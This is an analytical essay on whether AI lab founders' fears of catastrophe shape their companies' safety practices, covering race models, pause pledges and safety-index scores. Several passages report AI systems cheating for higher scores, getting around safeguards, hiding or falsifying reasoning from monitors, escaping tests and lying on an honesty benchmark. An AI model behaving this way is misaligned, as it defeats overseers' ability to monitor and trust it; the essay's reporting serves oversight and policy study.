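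The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the published formulas. At this value, differences in capability can be twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
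| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely here, and so does having more teams, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, so the closest races are the most dangerous. Full openness can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity is low and capability matters little.

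This complicates AI policy, since public leaderboards show every lab how close its rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and no lab could check that a rival had paused without learning something about that rival.

The model's most important result for founders who fear catastrophe is that teams may cut corners on safety if their enmity (e) is above zero, meaning that they would rather succeed themselves than see a rival succeed. This holds even though every team considers a disaster at least as bad as any other outcome, including a rival's success, and knows exactly how likely its own choices are to cause one. A founder who dreaded extinction but would be just as happy to see a competitor succeed would take every precaution, however many competitors there were.

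The founders of these labs have worried about who will control powerful AI. Sutskever warned Musk that Musk might end up with absolute control over AGI, and Amodei thinks it would be terrible for an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. Some of this distrust may be justified. A founder who fears catastrophe could therefore be hurrying because they fear the wrong person or state will win, rather than because they are indifferent to extinction.

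The model leaves out a lot. Its teams can't stay out of the race, slow down together or misjudge their own risk, and a losing team's AI never harms anyone. To reduce the danger, Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival would do both. The promise would help most in a close race, which is also when OpenAI would find it hardest to keep.

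### Musk's reason for building it first

In August 2026, Musk reportedly gave a much simpler reason for racing than Amodei's. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, for $60 billion, and Musk was addressing its staff for the first time. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* relays The Information's account, which came from five anonymous insiders. Musk said that xAI had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. He also said that AI would certainly become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did.

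Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it matters who builds AI first if nobody will be able to control it. The worked example illustrates this objection. If Musk's AI would be as dangerous as anyone else's, then m = r and the reduction in risk, w(r − m), is zero. Total risk stays at 0.30 whether xAI has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of winning.

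The argument needs another premise. One candidate is Musk's view, stated elsewhere, that developers can try to give an AI good values even if they can't control it later. Every lab would then be certain to lose control, but whether the AI looked after people or got rid of them could depend on who had built it. Musk's estimate of about a 20 per cent chance of annihilation fits this reading. If he also thinks loss of control is certain, he must expect most uncontrollable AIs to leave people alive. Landymore goes too far in treating uncontrollable AI as certain doom.

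The argument makes sense with that premise, but it doesn't support xAI's conduct. If everything depends on the values an AI has when it escapes control, checking those values is the most important work a lab can do. But xAI dropped its proposed tests for power-seeking and for resistance to changes in a model's values, and set a very loose limit on lying. Musk can't claim that xAI's values make m lower than r while his company does so little to check its models' values.

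Whether xAI has good reason to race also depends on which lab it would overtake. Gizmodo reports that Musk praised Anthropic at the same meeting, and Anthropic was the company he most needed to catch. A founder whose lab has a risk of 0.30 makes things worse by overtaking a lab with a risk of 0.20, even if he sincerely fears the technology.

Musk could also have reasons to hurry that wouldn't make anybody safer. The winner of the race might earn a fortune or hold great power before losing control of the AI. Or Musk may have explained himself better than a second-hand summary suggests. He was trying to motivate a newly acquired workforce, and "we must win" is a normal thing to say in such a speech.

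### Promises to pause if everyone else does

If competition forces worried founders to hurry, they should welcome an agreement to slow down. Several have said they would. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that he thought a pause would take international collaboration. Amodei, also at Davos, doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

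Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, explains why the joint, verifiable pause the company endorsed would be difficult. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic didn't propose what should trigger or end a pause, but promised research and discussions.

Four days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development "when needed" (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). They also listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argue that people will need such systems to solve alignment quickly enough. They may be right, but automated research is also the main thing that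 could make a slowdown necessary.

In late July, Amodei and Pachocki signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the end of the month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

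A founder who sincerely promises to pause if the other labs do is in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each lab is happy to stop if it can be sure that the rest will, but carries on if it has doubts. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor description of what the founders claim to want, because each lab in a true prisoner's dilemma would rather keep going even if all the others stopped. A promise to pause when the others do would then be false.

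Labs in an assurance game mainly need a way to check on each other, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for cheating. Anthropic's worry about labs that secretly carry on suggests that at least some competitors are in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever they say in public.

A conditional promise is also easy to make if nobody expects the condition to be met. The Future of Life Institute notes that none of the companies committed to moving first. A founder could make the same promise whether or not they wanted a pause, so it is weak evidence of what they want.

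Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" because it would only change who is in front. That is true of stopping for good, but much less so of slowing down for a while. Suppose the careful lab in the worked example takes extra time and halves its own risk, from 0.15 to 0.075. Total risk falls as long as its chance of winning stays above 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.045, so the lab could lose almost a third of its chance of winning and still make the world safer. A worried founder therefore doesn't have to wait for other labs to slow down first.

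Both leading labs have slowed down unilaterally, OpenAI in August 2026 and Anthropic in November. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* points out that OpenAI did so even though it had a stock-market listing in prospect and rivals close behind. OpenAI was reacting to an accident, and both delays were short, but they show that a lab can slow down a little without collapsing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that Pachocki wants such voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards.

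Amodei's September essay brought the rest of the founders closer to his position, at least in words. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Musk, who had called for a pause in 2023 but had not joined the AI companies' later calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". A month earlier, he had told Cursor's staff that they had to win. The two statements would be consistent if he wanted to race when others race and slow down when others slow down. But xAI was behind, so it also stood to gain if the leaders slowed down.

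Amodei also thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, above all China, because projects linked to the Chinese government would overtake them if they slowed any further. This is a serious argument against a long pause by American labs alone, but a much weaker one against using up part of the lead, which would be a good use of it if the danger is as great as he believes.

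### Do the founders mean it?

David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the September endorsements by telling OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Anthropic's delay in November partly meets this test. The test is fair but rough, because a sincere founder might also refuse to slow down alone, believing that this would let a more dangerous lab take the lead.

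Musk, Altman and Amodei were all worried about AI before they had AI companies of their own to promote, which is evidence that they believe their own warnings. Sutskever's email to Musk shows that OpenAI's founders also took AGI seriously in private, although it was about who would control AGI, not whether it would kill everyone. None of this proves that the founders still hold those views, or that they believe the particular percentages they give.

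A warning can be sincere and still be good publicity, because it signals to investors that the product is powerful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic published its June call for a pause days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The timing suggests a publicity motive, but a company that warns about AI several times a year will often do so near some financial milestone. Publicity also can't easily explain choices that cost money. According to Berkowitz, Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He may have had other reasons as well, but such an announcement seems unlikely to excite investors.

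Self-deception is harder to rule out. A founder may honestly believe that their lab is the safest because the belief lets them do what they already wanted to do. In the worked example, a small error is enough to make entering the race harmful. If the founder of the careful lab thinks its risk is 0.15 but it is really 0.35, entering raises total risk from 0.30 to 0.315, and the founder will feel just as responsible as if the estimate were right.

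Among people who fear AI, those who most underestimate the danger of their own lab are the most likely to start one, while those with a more accurate view stay out. Because of this selection effect, one would expect a field full of founders who each think they are the safe choice, even if everyone were honest.

Founders can guard against rationalizing the race by deciding in advance what evidence would change their minds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't specify what would convince him. Outside evaluators also help because they don't have a company to justify. Anthropic has given some of them access, while xAI didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey.

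### What competition doesn't explain

Competition explains rushed testing well, because each week of testing delays a launch, and a manager who fears losing customers, or losing the race to someone worse, has a reason to cut testing short. But it is a poor explanation for a missing model card, because a few people can write up completed tests in a short time, and this needn't delay anything.

A card could still hurt a company if it contained bad results or helped somebody sue. A company also can't write one honestly if nobody ran the tests, and then the missing card is a sign of haste after all. But Hendrycks said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in July 2025. If he was right, xAI had results and didn't publish them for more than a month. Anthropic, which was competing at least as hard, routinely published cards with its models.

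xAI's own record is the best evidence that competition wasn't to blame. In September 2025 it published a card for Grok 4 Fast that described tests from before the release. The race had not become any easier since July, so xAI could probably have afforded a card for Grok 4 as well.

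## What the cases show about founder imprinting

Musk and Amodei state similar odds of disaster and face much the same competition, but the Future of Life Institute scores xAI at 0.65 for safety and Anthropic at 2.66. Founder imprinting is the idea that founders' early beliefs shape their companies in lasting ways. Given the gap in scores, it can't be as simple as a founder's stated odds determining how careful the company is.

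### Four readings and their predictions

Imprinting may fail, in which case a founder's beliefs about catastrophe would have no lasting effect on the lab, and it would do whatever its customers, investors, competitors and regulators pushed it to do.

A founder's warnings may also change what a company says without changing its practices. Executives would repeat the warnings and the safety framework would include them, but the tests would not improve.

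Alternatively, founders may pass on their theory of what makes AI safe and their priorities when safety conflicts with other goals, but not their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Two founders who both put that risk at 20 per cent could then build very different labs.

A founder's concern about catastrophic risk may last only if something in the company sustains it, such as recruits who share it, a legal structure that protects it, or a team with the authority to stop a launch.

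| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinting fails | Labs under the same outside pressure behave alike | Lasting differences that follow the founders' beliefs |
| Talk only | Warnings spread through the company, but its precautions are no better than a calmer founder's | Costly precautions that nobody outside demanded |
| Theory and priorities | A lab is strong where its founder thinks safety comes from and weak where the founder sees no point | A lab that neglects what its founder thinks matters most |
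| Carriers needed | Precautions last where recruits, rules or authority protect them | Precautions that last without any such support, or disappear despite it |

These readings can overlap. For example, a founder might pass on priorities rather than a probability estimate and still need the right recruits to maintain those priorities.

### The four labs compared

The scores below come from the summer 2026 AI Safety Index.

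| Lab and founder | Stated risk | Founder's theory of safety | Founder's authority | Score | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Musk | 10–20% that AI "goes bad"; later 20% for annihilation | An AI that seeks the truth will value people | Runs the company | 0.65 (F) | Weak limits, and a model released in breach of one |
| OpenAI, Altman | No number; "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence (2015) | Release models step by step and learn from their use | Chief executive; can overrule safety advisers, though the board can reverse him | 2.28 (C) | Promises that depend on Altman's judgement or on competitors |
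| Anthropic, Amodei | 10–25% for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Lead the field and make competitors more careful | Chief executive | 2.66 (C+) | Careful with each release, but fast |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | "Non-zero"; refuses to give a number | Independent oversight, and cooperation between labs | Chair since August 2026; Google has the final say | 2.01 (C) | Founders asked for outside oversight and Google refused |

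The gaps in the last column have little in common. Founders' insincerity might explain why a lab broke a safety limit, but not why Google turned down an independent board that DeepMind's founders spent years requesting.

xAI broke its August 2025 limit on lying within about a week of publishing it. Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, lied on 71.9 per cent of the questions in the MASK honesty test, when the limit was 50 per cent, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach. It argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks, and that the result was no serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant.

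The first argument is reasonable as far as misuse goes. The second is much weaker, because a coding agent runs programs, which gives it more opportunities than a chatbot has to get around its supervisors.

### Meta and Mistral

Meta's founder has expressed less alarm about AI than xAI's, but Meta has the better safety grade. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, called deception by AI one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said the company focused more on dangers it could already see. Meta scored 1.32, twice xAI's score, and got a higher letter grade in five of the six domains. Both companies got an F in the sixth, existential safety.

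Meta's score has risen since the winter, when it was 1.10. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company has put more emphasis on catastrophic risk since its 2025 leadership reshuffle. Its new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had earlier written a paper with xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors make biological weapons. A senior recruit may therefore have done more for safety at Meta than its founder. But new laws came into force over the same period, and they may explain the improvement instead.

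Mistral, a French lab, came last with 0.33. Its chief executive and co-founder, Arthur Mensch, attributed talk of AI surpassing people to a "very religious" fascination (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 he said that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". Mistral has no published safety framework, and being much smaller than Google is a poor excuse, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including the start-ups Cohere and Magic.

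Mistral looks like a clear case of imprinting, because the founder doubts the danger and the company does little about it. But founders can pass on doubt about catastrophic risk much more easily than fear of it. A doubtful founder only has to leave the safety team out of the budget, while a fearful one has to persuade hundreds of people to do slow, expensive work that customers may never notice.

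### What nine companies can establish

Across all nine companies in the index, founders' fear is associated with better safety practice. Founders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have publicly warned of extinction or something close to it, and their companies average 1.90. The other five average 0.77. Of the 126 possible groups of four companies, only four average 1.90 or higher, so a group chosen at random would do so about 3 per cent of the time.

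That figure depends on who counts as worried and which companies are included. The chief executive of Z.ai signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. With Z.ai in the worried group, the figure rises to about 6 per cent (7 in 126). Without the three Chinese companies, which work under different laws and disclose less, it is 13 per cent (2 in 15).

Even a low figure wouldn't show that the founders' fear caused the better practice. The richest labs can afford the most testing, and their founders may warn more because they see the most powerful models first.

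Founders who are more worried about catastrophe don't always produce more careful labs. xAI is not a careful lab despite its founder's fears, and Meta, whose founder is calmer, does better than xAI. But nine companies are far too few to measure how much founders matter after accounting for money, country and the age of the company.

### Musk's warnings and xAI's falling grade

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because the founder stays the same. Musk continued his warnings in spring 2026, when he told the jurors in his case against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all". Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute's score for xAI fell by nearly half. xAI did not return the survey, which may have lowered its score, but the drop still counts against the idea that Musk's concern about catastrophe affects the company's practice.

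xAI's fall fits better with the idea that Musk passes on his dislike of filters to the company. Reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing the large number of sexualised images that Grok produced. A company that regards refusals as censorship could easily launch an image generator without enough safeguards.

But Musk already disliked filters in 2023, so that dislike can't by itself explain the later fall in xAI's grades. Since then, xAI has launched image tools, where weak filters did far more harm than they had in a chatbot, and most of the remaining co-founders have left, giving Musk more direct control. xAI's grades for governance and information sharing, which have little to do with filters, also fell. The trend may since have reversed, because xAI has updated its framework and Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports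 on a newer model than any the reviewers saw.

The talk-only reading also fits xAI poorly, because Musk's warnings barely appear in the company's official statements. The institute found that xAI does not publicly share information about extreme risks. Reviewers called the company "largely silent on most policy questions", apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed. xAI's framework treats the escape of a superintelligent AI as speculation. Someone reading only the company's official documents would hardly guess that Musk sees a one in five chance of AI annihilating humanity.

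Anthropic's warnings have spread through the whole company, and the view that such warnings are only talk has more support there. The institute observes that Anthropic's public warnings became sharper while its unilateral commitments became weaker. However, Anthropic also restricted Mythos when its own policy probably didn't require it to, and later delayed training its next model. Both decisions gave up more revenue or time than talk alone would have, though the company had selfish reasons for the first.

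### Theories and priorities

A founder's theory of safety explains some of a lab's conduct that the founder's stated probability of catastrophe can't. Amodei thinks a careful company can improve its competitors' behaviour, and that it can do this best as a leader in the field. Someone who believed that would build a lab that moves fast and publishes a lot about its precautions. Anthropic does move fast, and its highest grade in the index is a B+ for information sharing. Altman believes in releasing models gradually and learning from their use. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on how people misuse its models, and it gets credit for these reports in the index.

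These matches between founders' remarks and labs' conduct are weaker evidence of imprinting than they seem, because anyone who already knows how a lab behaves can usually find a remark by its founder that seems to explain it. Altman's theory also grew partly out of OpenAI's experience with GPT-2, so the company's practice may have shaped his theory.

Musk provides a fairer test because he announced his theory three months before xAI launched, so he could not have fitted it to the company's conduct. He expected an AI that seeks the truth to be safe. If xAI had absorbed this theory, it would not have compromised on honesty, even if it compromised on other things. Instead, it set a weak limit on lying and then broke it.

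xAI does seem to share some of Musk's priorities, above all speed and few refusals. Employees learn a founder's priorities from what he praises, pays for and complains about every week, but a theory about how superintelligence will regard humanity may never come up in a meeting about next week's launch.

The evidence for founder imprinting is far from complete. Devin Kim, the engineer who sued xAI, says that Musk asked for proper safety testing and a manager ignored the request. If Kim is right, the weak testing at xAI in 2025 didn't simply reflect Musk's priorities.

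### What carries a founder's concern

xAI started with a legal structure that might have helped to carry Musk's concern. According to the Future of Life Institute, it became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023, with the purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. It gave up that status in May 2024, the same month in which it signed the Seoul safety commitments. A year later it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation. The status might not have changed much, but giving it up quietly while signing a public pledge suggests which of the two xAI was more willing to be bound by.

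Anthropic has more support of this kind. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members, who have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy requires both the board and the trust to approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose greater risks. This is a useful check, because that argument is convenient for every lab. But the institute couldn't tell whether the trust can veto other decisions about risk, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even with the trust in place.

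Recruits may do more than trustees to preserve a founder's concern about risk. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic safety researcher who criticised xAI over Grok 4, said in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic may promote worried people, or people may become more worried as they learn more. In either case, the company's senior staff would still be worried if Amodei left.

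Google DeepMind is the hardest case for a theory that stresses founders' authority. Its founders lost their fight for independent oversight, yet it scores three times as high as xAI, whose founder can order almost anything. One possible explanation is that DeepMind's safety researchers inherited the concern that Legg and Hassabis started with. The institute reports that the lab gives $5 million to $15 million a year to outside safety researchers, and it found no such programme at xAI. Another possible explanation is that Google is rich and cautious and would test its products carefully whoever had founded the lab.

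A founder's power to impose precautions matters less than whether the founder or someone else uses it to hire people and make rules that are hard to ignore.

### Why founders still in charge are a weak test

While a founder still runs the company, outsiders can hardly tell whether an imprint would last. Suppose a worried founder runs a lab that tests its models carefully. Her early beliefs may have shaped the lab, or she may have told the staff last week to be careful. If careful testing is equally likely in either case, observing it doesn't help outsiders tell whether imprinting occurred.

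Now suppose she leaves and her successor is much less worried. Careful testing might have a 60 per cent chance of continuing if she left an imprint and a 20 per cent chance if she didn't. If it does continue, that is evidence of an imprint, because it is three times as likely with one as without.

Musk, Altman and Amodei are all still in charge, so most of the evidence about their labs can't separate founder imprinting from the influence of current leadership. Cases where leaders change their minds are slightly more informative. If Anthropic's early promise to pause had become part of the company's identity, it would probably have survived its leaders' doubts. Instead, Anthropic's current leaders removed it after less than two and a half years. The company seems to have followed its present leadership more than its early commitments.

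Hassabis's move in August 2026 may provide a better test. If DeepMind keeps its safety staff and its rules on misalignment under Koray Kavukcuoglu, even when they delay a model Google badly wants, its founders probably had a lasting influence. The test won't be perfect, since Hassabis is still the lab's chair.

### Fear among the staff

Founders' fears can also spread to employees without changing what the company releases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

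The employees' reasons are that models trained by trial and error learn to cheat for a higher score, sometimes by getting around safeguards, and that the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it.

Two dozen sources are a small share of the staff, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But there are other signs of concern. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two other researchers there joined him in warning publicly that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed the July statement on slowing down.

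It is less obvious that the employees got their fear from the founders. Altman's public tone has become much calmer since 2015, while Amodei's has become more urgent, yet Mills found similar fears at both companies. Employees at both have experience with models that break out of tests and hide their reasoning, which could frighten people whatever their chief executive says.

The sources also disagree about how executives see the risks. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Coxon said almost the opposite, that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. The two accounts could describe different people, or an executive could be terrified of superintelligence in general and still underestimate the model the company is about to launch.

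OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August after finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said the same week that it had no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two. The founders' stated odds of catastrophe would have predicted the reverse. OpenAI's recent serious accident and its plan to release a model near its highest danger threshold explain the difference much better.

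The delay was also brief. As OpenAI prepared to release Astra in early September, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Both companies have much more powerful models that they haven't released. Employees' fears could be the reason, but a lab may also withhold a model for ordinary reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell.

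Holding back a release may not reduce the danger much either. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and producing data, so it could still speed up the development of later models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If employees persuaded their companies to stop public releases, the most visible part of the companies' practice, but not internal use, much of the risk would remain.

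Coxon's position suggests why great fear of AI can coexist with little restraint in building it. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he doesn't think Anthropic is cutting corners on safety now. He fears that competition will eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks. An employee can do excellent safety work and still have no influence over how fast the industry moves.

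### Laws and commitments as rival causes

Some safety conduct that looks like a founder's influence may come from governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Legal requirements can explain two of xAI's statements without reference to Musk's beliefs. In the framework it wrote for SB 53, xAI said that employees could report violations anonymously, and by June 2026 it was describing its whole system of internal governance as "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws".

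New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require AI developers to publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Laws of this kind probably improve labs' documents more than their tests. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 sets up a "foundational but limited" system, and questioned whether a law centred on disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk. The AI Safety Index can't show whether SB 53 improved even xAI's documents, because its grading sheets on safety frameworks used the August 2025 version of xAI's framework rather than the one the company wrote for the law.

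Anthropic and xAI both have to comply with SB 53, so the law also can't explain why they differ by as much as two points. One possible explanation is that founders affect how a company responds to pressure.

Two episodes from 2026 support this. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the Defense Department's retaliation against Anthropic, which had refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. OpenAI said at the time that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. In the autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google sent representatives to a New York City Council hearing on AI safety, but SpaceX stayed away despite a subpoena addressed to Musk and its AI unit. SpaceX agreed to testify only after the council said it would go to court, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council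 on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026).

These differences count against the idea that imprinting fails completely, though they may reflect what the founders want today rather than anything lasting. xAI also accepts some oversight. In May it signed an agreement with the American government to test its models, as did Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

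The most interesting pressure on xAI came on 3 December 2026, when officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

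SpaceX has agreed to create the kind of team that Musk called a "fake department with no power" in February. If the team appears by the deadline, the White House will deserve most of the credit. Musk's influence will show in whether the team can delay a launch.

Rules that apply to every lab will make founders' influence harder to detect. Suppose, hypothetically, that one founder's lab would choose to test each model for two weeks and another's for ten. An outsider would see an eight-week difference. If a law then required at least eight weeks, the first lab would extend its testing to eight and the difference would shrink to two. If the law required twelve, the difference would disappear. The outsider might conclude that founders no longer matter, although the original difference would return once the law lapsed.

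Researchers can no longer learn much about a founder from whether a lab has a safety framework. They could learn something about Anthropic from its decision to publish the first one in 2023, but METR's list of twelve companies with frameworks now includes Meta, Nvidia and xAI, whose leaders talk about AI risk in very different ways. As safety teams and audits also become standard, researchers will have to look at choices the rules leave open, such as whether a lab tests for longer than the law requires and who can stop a release.
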